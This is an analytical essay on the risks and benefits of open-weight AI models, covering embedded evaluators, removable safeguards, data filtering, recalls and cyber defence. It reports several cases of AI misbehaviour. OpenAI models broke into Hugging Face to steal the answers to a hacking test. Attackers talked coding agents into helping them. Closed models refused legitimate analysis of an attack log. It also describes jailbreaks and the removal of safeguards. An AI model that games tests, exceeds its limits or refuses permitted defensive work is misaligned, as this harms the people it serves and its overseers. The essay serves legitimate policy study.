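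According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can require some redactions to what METR publishes but can't veto it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier, stricter terms, which let Anthropic block the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers saw only the company's internal report and none of the evidence behind it.

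The closer access soon led to a disagreement over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold the company had set for the danger of AI taking over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR drew partly on a private version of the risk report and a large amount of unpublished data. Publishing the weights would not have settled the question, because the answer depended on how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic.

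However, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

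OpenAI's programme is more restricted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company.

METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire is studying the internal activity of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They want to know whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models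 have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them purely internal, and will be able to read their raw chains of thought, as anyone can with OpenAI's open models. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

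There are some protections. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, will report which of its requests the company refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

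Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no set standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise.

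### What each kind of access can reveal

People who download a model can study it closely, but the download doesn't show them what happened during development or how the company uses and monitors its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use their models internally long before they release them, and a misaligned model could do damage in that time, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends heavily on the company's conduct, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to alarms.

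Public weights also let researchers work independently of the developer. They can study the model without the company's approval or a six-week deadline, and the company can't redact their results. Hostile critics get the same access as friendly ones, and if two researchers disagree, a third can repeat the work. Inspectors inside a company have none of this independence, and so far they are there because the company invited them.

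Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to read a report and form their own view of the risk, because they stand to suffer from a catastrophe and have less to gain than company staff from moving quickly. Published evidence would also show which evaluators are competent, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's heavily redacted November assessment falls well short of this standard. Cotra expected that some reports would, and accepts that companies will insist on some redactions.

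Cotra asks companies and evaluators to publish evidence, which they can do without publishing a model. They could describe what happened in training and how often the monitoring failed, and nobody could use this to run the model. Some of the evidence might still help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions, but a government could limit what companies may redact.

Open-weight developers need this kind of scrutiny too. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test the finished model, but the download doesn't show how earlier versions behaved inside Moonshot or what its staff noticed and decided to ignore.

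## What control is lost once the weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can study it more freely, but its developer can no longer see how people use it, keep its safeguards in place, or withdraw it if something goes wrong. The owner of a closed model keeps these controls, but they are imperfect because users can trick the model, thieves can steal its weights, and the owner can misuse it. How much a release reduces safety therefore depends partly on how well each control worked before.

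### Seeing how people use the model

A closed developer can watch for misuse because every request passes through its servers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to find and stop people who got around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

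Nobody can track everything people do with a model that runs on strangers' machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is even for researchers to find out where open models have spread and how people use them. The paper counts more than 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but that figure doesn't measure how many users meant harm.

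Some people choose open models because their use isn't monitored. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images online. The charity found that offenders prefer open models for making such images because the software runs offline on their own devices, where there is little chance of moderation. These are image models and the harm is not existential, but a person planning a biological attack would have the same reason to avoid a monitored service.

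Researchers have looked for ways to recover some oversight. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but common modifications can make the mark undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other, though Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a site the size of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Both techniques help only with copies that somebody finds. Companies that host open models could monitor their paying customers, but anyone who objected could run the model privately.

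Monitoring a closed model also has gaps. A customer can split a harmful project into a series of innocent-looking questions, and someone who stole the weights could run the model unmonitored, just as anyone could if the company had published them. Stolen weights would probably reach fewer people than published ones, though.

The most serious gap is that nobody has to monitor the company that monitors the customers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most about authoritarian governments having powerful models. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. Keeping that model's weights private would not protect anyone from the Chinese government.

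### Keeping the safeguards in place

A closed developer usually trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters that check what goes in and comes out. People who download a model can leave out the filters and remove the refusals with further training. In November 2025 Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to have no safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of them were versions of gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had tested before the release how dangerous a hostile user could make it.

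Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining a model for a harmless purpose made it more willing to give harmful answers. A university that taught a model a neglected language might weaken its refusals without noticing.

Several research groups have tried to train refusals, or a kind of forgetting, that would survive hostile retraining. They measure success by how many training steps a defence withstands, where each step adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. These groups often report strong results for their own defences. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps, and the more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

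Users of a closed model can't retrain it at will, but they can sometimes jailbreak it by wording a request so that it answers when it should refuse. Anthropic says that its staff, two governments and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic still suspects that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, and it expects someone to find a universal method eventually. It plans to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful ones by monitoring.

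Safeguards fail in both open and closed models, but only the developer of a closed model can repair them for everyone. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open model can post the result, and people with no technical skill can then download a version that never refuses.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can always remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous information out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text about dangerous biology from the training data for some of them.

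The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues works in two stages. A computer first finds documents that contain at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, which is quick and takes little computing power. A small AI model then identifies which of those documents are really about dangerous biology. Together, the two stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training.

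O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, chosen so that the answers were not dangerous. The filtered models did much worse on these than the unfiltered one. They saw no loss on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and common sense.

Next they tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after training could withstand.

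That is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues doubt it is enough. They say 300 million tokens is not very much, and anyone equipped to do a little retraining could cheaply do more. An attacker might have more trouble finding good material to train on. The harmless set of documents and questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous set would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

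The main limitation of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. An existing defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, made the models much worse at using such passages. But every defence they tried failed when they both retrained the model and supplied the text.

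How much this matters depends on what a novice could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds little if a search engine can find the dangerous passage, because the user could have read it directly. But a capable model might find and combine sources that a novice would never understand. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, so a model without knowledge of virology may also search it poorly. As of their 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

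Filtering also works better on knowledge than on attitudes. When other researchers removed insulting or generally harmful text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs exact facts to help with virology, and only a few documents contain them, but it can be rude or obliging without learning any particular facts. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning about some weapons but would do little to stop it from deceiving its user.

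Filtering training data may work less well for hacking than for biology, because attackers and defenders both need to know how software breaks. When Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, for example, the model kept most of its hacking ability.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Much of what a terrorist would want to know about viruses is also useful for making vaccines, so a company that relies on filtering has to train two models if it wants one with this knowledge for vaccine researchers and one without it for the public. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both from a single training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, an American technology company, and they collaborated with Anthropic. Amodei cited their research in his July statement as a promising way to make open-weight models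 safer.

One training method adds small extra blocks of weights, called modules, throughout the model, with one set for each dangerous subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the main weights, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The method also switches on a module at random during some of the ordinary training, so that the main model learns to work with or without it.

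Developers can delete the virology module after training and keep the rest of the model. A company could then publish the weights of the version without the module, and users who downloaded it would have no virology module to reactivate. Vetted laboratories could still use the complete model.

Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. If a model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary one did halfway through its training, it scores 0.5 on virology. A score of 1 means it has lost no ability on the topic. They first tried the method on children's stories, treating a few topics as if they were dangerous. The topics they kept scored 0.95 on average, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. One deleted topic, stories about deadlines, scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. Scores for deleted topics stay well above zero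 because a model trained on other English text can still partly predict stories about deadlines.

The next model had 800 million weights, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules removed about as much knowledge as filtering did, and it took one training run instead of five.

The modules even beat filtering when half of the training documents had no subject label. The filter let the unlabelled documents through, and the model learned from them, scoring 0.85 on the subjects it was not supposed to know. The model with modules scored 0.60 after deletion, apparently because a module that already specialises in a subject absorbs most of what the model learns about it from unlabelled documents. This could be valuable in practice, since nobody can accurately label text on the scale of the internet. But the method might work less well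 with real labelling mistakes, which are not random.

There are good reasons not to rely on modules yet. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic had not used it in any product when they published in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 500 times as many weights as the largest model they tested. To simulate a "limited adversary", they used only about half a million tokens to try to reteach the deleted subjects, while O'Brien and colleagues had used about 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more material could recover part of the deleted knowledge.

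In their tests of models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger stripped models were better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones. The larger models also fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but this is less reassuring than it first appears. An attacker cares about what the published model can do, and how much more an unpublished version could do makes no difference to that.

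AE Studio is already promoting a larger plan, in which America would build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous abilities before release. Experiments on models this small don't show that anyone could do that safely.

### What Casper thinks remains unsolved

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, thinks open models spread power and make safety research possible, and that a good future with AI may need them. He also thinks developers can do a lot to reduce the danger, and he and his colleagues list 16 technical problems for them to work on.

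He is most discouraged about defences that developers add after training. In 2025 he told an audience that it was hard to overstate how limited the progress on them had been. He and his colleagues say that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious. They are not sure that it can ever be made laborious enough to stop a serious attacker. Filtering training data is more promising, but nobody knows whether a very capable model could work out dangerous facts from the harmless text that remains. One attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data had little effect, and developers publish too little about their filters for others to work out why.

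Casper and colleagues also checked what the developers of ten of the most popular open-weight models of 2025 had disclosed by that October. Six mentioned filtering or choosing training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what would happen if someone retrained its model to do harm, and none mentioned training a model to resist such retraining. Some may have done this work without reporting it, but people who downloaded the other nine models had no published evidence of how well their safeguards would withstand retraining.

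Developers have little commercial reason to remove knowledge from their models more carefully, because removal can make a model less useful and they may lose users to less careful competitors.

### Withdrawing the model

Even if a developer filters its data and tests the model thoroughly, it may discover a serious problem only after launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back, but it could not have done the same for people running their own copies of gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

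A much larger recall followed in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the order recalled a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people.

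The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the Commerce Department about this (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

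On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests from programmers. Within three weeks, the government had found what it considered a fault, Anthropic had withdrawn the model, and every customer had received a version with new protection and could no longer use the old one.

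If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the government could have told Anthropic to close its service and American websites to delete the weights. Casper and colleagues accept that such steps can make a model much harder to get, but nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Hospitals and banks would probably have obeyed an order to stop using the model, but the criminals and foreign intelligence services that the order was meant to keep out would have had no reason to comply.

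Recall has its own dangers, because whoever controls it can also switch off useful models. The June order weakened the cyber defences of American allies who had come to depend on the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic thought the government was mistaken, and said the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent legal process. Users of a downloaded model don't have to worry about losing it overnight, which is an advantage for a hospital or a foreign government.

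Recalling a model also doesn't reduce its owner's power. Anthropic kept the weights after the order, and its American staff could still use them. The order also would not have stopped anyone who had already stolen the weights.

Recalling one model also doesn't help much if people can download another that does the same thing. According to a summary by gmagazine, Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the flaws that had led to the order, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Kimi K2.7 couldn't match Fable 5's stronger abilities, which the government may have feared a better jailbreak would expose. But anyone who wanted to repeat the hacking in the report could have done so with a free download throughout the shutdown. As open models improve, recalling a closed model will remove fewer abilities from circulation.

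## Does giving everyone the same model help defenders more than attackers?

Withholding a model does little to stop attackers who can download a similar one. Supporters of open release say that withholding models also hurts the people under attack, who need strong models because criminals and hostile governments will get them anyway. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers already use AI agents without any guardrails. "Defenders need the same capabilities," he said, adding that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone.

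This equal-arms argument depends on whom a restriction delays. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) mathematically models three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can steal or distil a withheld model, or use a rival foreign one. Defenders, such as small companies and volunteer programmers, often lack these options. Opportunists would do harm only if it were easy.

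In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, the attackers have a 61% chance of having found one, and the defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both chances to 100%, which is a larger increase for the defenders. Withholding the model gives attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

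Opportunists complicate this result because they would probably never have found a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. The release may still be worthwhile if defenders use the model well and the opportunists do little damage. Commey compared keeping a model closed, giving selected defenders a head start, releasing it with safeguards, and releasing it with almost none. Each policy came out best under some assumptions. The acquisition times are also assumed, so Commey's comparison can't establish which policy is best for a real release.

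### When having the same weapon doesn't help

Giving everyone the same weapon protects people only if the weapon is also useful for defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Giving everyone a bomb would not have protected anyone, because a bomb can't stop another bomb from going off. The threat of retaliation would deter most people, but not someone who was willing to die.

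Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Their motives might include hatred, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. They are a tiny fraction of humanity, but if enough people have the means, some of those people will also have the motive. A technology can be dangerous in this way if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. For example, most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably would not last long if the same team could make a germ that killed billions.

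Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that such a technology is impossible, though he doesn't claim to know that it is possible. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and warned against relying too much on governance. That warning matters because Bostrom thinks full protection would require constant surveillance of the whole world.

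Unlike bombs, language models can help with defence. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to releasing a model only if the model makes some devastating attack much easier and defenders can't use it to stop nearly all such attacks.

### Five holders or a million

Suppose that five organisations have a model that could help cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attempting one in any year. The chance that none of them tries in a given year is 0.999^5, or about 99.5%, so defenders would face about a 0.5% chance of at least one attempt each year.

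Now suppose a million people have the model, and each is a thousand times less likely than any one of the five organisations to attempt a catastrophe.

| | Five holders | A million holders |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a given holder makes an attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average number of attempts a year, if each holder tries at most once | 0.005 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one attempt in a year | 0.5% | 63% |
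| Chance of at least one attempt in ten years | 5% | over 99.99% |

On average, the million holders make 200 times as many attempts as the five organisations. If nobody can stop the five organisations' attempts, wide access is equally safe only if defenders stop about 99.5% of the million holders' attempts. If defenders could stop half of the five organisations' attempts, they would have to stop 99.75% of the million holders' attempts.

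So it isn't enough for supporters of wide access to say that it would improve defence. Suppose defenders stop half of all attempts when five organisations have the model, and 90% when everyone has it. The yearly chance of a successful attack would still rise from about 0.25% to nearly 10%.

The probabilities are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. With no defence in either case, the two worlds would be equally dangerous if either each of the five organisations had about an 18% chance of making an attempt each year, or each of the million people had a 1-in-200-million chance. Nobody knows how far either group can be trusted. The five organisations' choices may also be linked, since one government could give orders to all of them. A closed model also has more than five potential attackers, because employees might steal it and customers might get past its safeguards.

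The calculation also treats every attempt as equally destructive. A government with a data centre and an army could do much more damage than one person with a rented computer, and many lone attackers would fail even if nobody tried to stop them. But a single success could be enough if the weapon spreads by itself.

Finally, the calculation leaves out hidden abuse. One of the five organisations could use its model for years to spy on opponents or manipulate an election without attempting anything the calculation counts as a catastrophe. Outsiders without a comparable model might have trouble noticing. Someone who thinks this is the main danger could accept the arithmetic and still want wide access.

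Cybersecurity is a favourable test for the equal-arms argument because attackers and defenders need the same skill to find flaws, whether to exploit them or repair them. Defenders can also distribute a fix worldwide within hours, while protecting people from a new biological virus takes much longer. Most victims of a cyberattack recover, so defence can be valuable even if it stops far fewer than 99.5% of attacks.

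### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the usual filters to measure the most they could do.

Hugging Face had published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), five days earlier, before it knew who was behind the attack. The disclosure confirms that the company turned to an open-weight model after closed ones had blocked its work. An AI system that sorts security alerts had helped to detect the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer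 Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", which means they did not refuse all of it.

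In its disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with analysing the attack. Some retellings overstate the model's role, including Nvidia's, which said Hugging Face had also used it to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but does not say that GLM-5.2 did any of this. The incident is good evidence that an open model can speed up an investigation, but weak evidence that one can stop an attack.

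The incident does count against relying only on closed models. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on its own models, and the safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered the victim.

Other defenders have had similar trouble. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) that he still uses an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly refuse to process real attack material. Willison (2026) complains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the incident. He thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect.

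But a company can relax its restrictions for defenders without publishing a model's weights. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. Hugging Face itself says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That would avoid the refusals and keep stolen passwords and other sensitive data on the defender's own systems, which vetted access to somebody else's service can't do.

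Hugging Face also defended itself without the same model as its attacker. It used GLM-5.2, which was reportedly about as good as GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The attacking model, an OpenAI prototype, was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new that month. Hugging Face needed a model that was good enough for the job and wouldn't refuse to do it, so this case doesn't show that developers need to publish their most powerful models.

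The incident was also not a full test of defence against a malicious attacker. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the AI "wasn't trying to break things" and only simulated destructive cloud commands. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the attacker was unusual for its speed and independence, not for its methods. Ordinary precautions, such as limiting what each account can do, would still help.

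### Defenders who are left out

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance made the incident its main example. Cybersecurity Dive counted 37 founding companies, and Nvidia's list of partners has since grown past 100. The alliance argues that defenders who depend on a few closed systems can lose access when they need it most, while open models let them study and adapt their tools and keep sensitive data on their own systems.

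The alliance admits that people can misuse open models or weaken their safeguards, but says such risks are "not unique to open systems". That is true, but it doesn't show whether open or closed systems carry more risk. Many of the contributions the alliance lists don't depend on publishing a powerful model's weights. These include digitally signed software patches, a safer file format and a Microsoft system that uses several AI agents to find bugs. Defenders could use most of them alongside closed models.

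Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who writes as antirez, argues that open-source maintainers outside the AI companies' security programmes can't find all the bugs that a strong model would reveal. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, yet banks and governments depend on their code. Meanwhile, he says, people with "the right interests" can get access to the best models, or train open ones to be better at hacking. Maintainers would then know less about the flaws in their software than the people who want to attack it.

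Wider access could help a lot here, because different maintainers know different programs. Commey argues that additional maintainers cover software and languages that more copies of one defensive system would miss. But the attackers Sanfilippo describes also rely partly on open models, so releasing a stronger open model would help both sides. AI companies could instead admit far more maintainers to their programmes. That would solve only part of the problem at best, since checking volunteers in dozens of countries takes time, and the American order of June 2026 cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 at once.

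Smaller organisations might benefit as well. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that AI agents seem mainly to help attackers, but that they could also test the defences of organisations that can't afford a professional tester. Hardware limits this benefit, since a small charity probably can't run the best open model itself and will have to pay someone to host it or use a weaker one.

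### Why patching speed decides who gains

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes and tests a fix and users install it. Publishing the fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

AI has made this race faster. Google found that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that watches for repairs to widely used software, works out what was wrong and attacks without human help. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, also reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of the 21 October repair of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Most of these programs did not work.

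Giving everyone a good bug-finding model therefore helps some defenders much more than others. A web browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test a fix for weeks before installing it on medical equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI tools. Defenders in critical industries are slow to adopt them because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers can use them without waiting for such checks.

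AI can speed up repairs as well as attacks. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), open models can sort bug reports, draft patches and write tests, including for private code that a company can't send to an outside service. But if a cheap model raises many false alarms, checking them may cost more than the model saves. If a volunteer maintainer already has more bug reports than they can handle, reports from many strangers using the same model could add to the backlog.

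One compromise is to give defenders a head start. Security researchers often do this with software flaws, telling the maker privately and waiting for a patch before they publish. A developer could give a new model to selected defenders first and release the weights later. Commey points out that this works only if the defenders finish installing their protection before the release and before attackers find a substitute for the model.

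Suppose the head start lasts six months and attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute, as Commey assumes. If defenders need one month on average to install their protection, they have about a 93% chance of doing so in time under Commey's condition. If they need a year on average, their chance is only about 32%. A head start could therefore be very useful to a cloud company but nearly useless to a water utility with decades-old equipment.

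In the long run, defenders might gain the advantage by using AI to find flaws before software is released, or to rewrite old programs more securely. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in early polls, experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. One reason is that defenders have to guard every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. The *International AI Safety Report* says it is uncertain which side benefits more, and that this depends partly on who gets access to models.

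Google's figures are worrying but hard to interpret. In August 2026, Google counted 22 flaws that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew about them. The monthly figure was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. AI may have caused much of the increase, but investigators may also have become better at noticing such attacks. The count doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used closed ones.

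### Which models attackers use

The equal-arms argument assumes that attackers already have strong models. The evidence from 2026 supports this, but many of those models are closed. For *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), researchers at the security group Cisco Talos collected records of what attackers had typed into tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Most had persuaded the models to help, usually without any clever trick. Often they only had to say that they had permission. One attacker whose model refused switched to an uncensored model, which did the task.

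The Talos records can't be used to estimate how common open models are among attackers, because the researchers studied traces left by cloud-based tools. Someone who used only a downloaded model might not appear in the records. The Russian-speaking hackers whom Google described combined leading models with ones hosted on local machines. SecureWorld reports that criminals also use open models with the refusals removed for fraud and phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other private information).

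Attackers don't always need their own hardware either. Markovic (2026), *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over other people's poorly protected models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

It is less clear how far AI turns amateurs into serious attackers. Google warned in September that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a government (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Talos found that skill still mattered a great deal. Novices could make working malware, but it did little and they struggled to improve it, while experts built far more sophisticated tools. If that remains true, releasing a model will add fewer capable attackers than the number of downloads suggests. But future models may need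 less guidance from their users, which would bring the world closer to the one Bostrom fears.

Banning open models would not have stopped many of these attackers, because closed models have been easy enough to misuse. But as closed developers get better at refusing criminals, more of them will fall back on open models, like the attacker who switched to an uncensored one. Each improvement in a closed model's safeguards will then prevent less harm.

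## How much does an open model add to the danger of a man-made pandemic?

The idea that everyone should have the same tools is much harder to defend in biology than in cybersecurity, because nobody can send out a vaccine as quickly as a software patch. But publishing a model makes a pandemic more likely only if it helps someone do what they couldn't have done with a search engine, a textbook or the models already available.

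Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea of marginal risk into a six-step analysis in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst first specifies who might attack, how, and with what resources. The next two steps are to describe how serious the threat already is without open models and how well society already defends against it. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily new defences could compensate, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

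The results differ a lot by type of harm. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, because people were retraining them to make sexual images of particular women and nobody could stop it. They found little marginal risk from open models that search for software flaws, since attackers had long had other tools for that. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six may still have been right, but they could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger.

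The answer depends heavily on the baseline. An open model adds a lot of danger compared with a closed one whose safeguards work, but much less if anyone can trick the closed model into giving the same help. Comparing each release only with earlier open models is misleading, because each one may look harmless next to the last. If ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of an attack by a tenth, together they make an attack about 2.6 times as likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up in this way. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations as of November 2026 still didn't compare open models systematically with any baseline.

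### The missing control group

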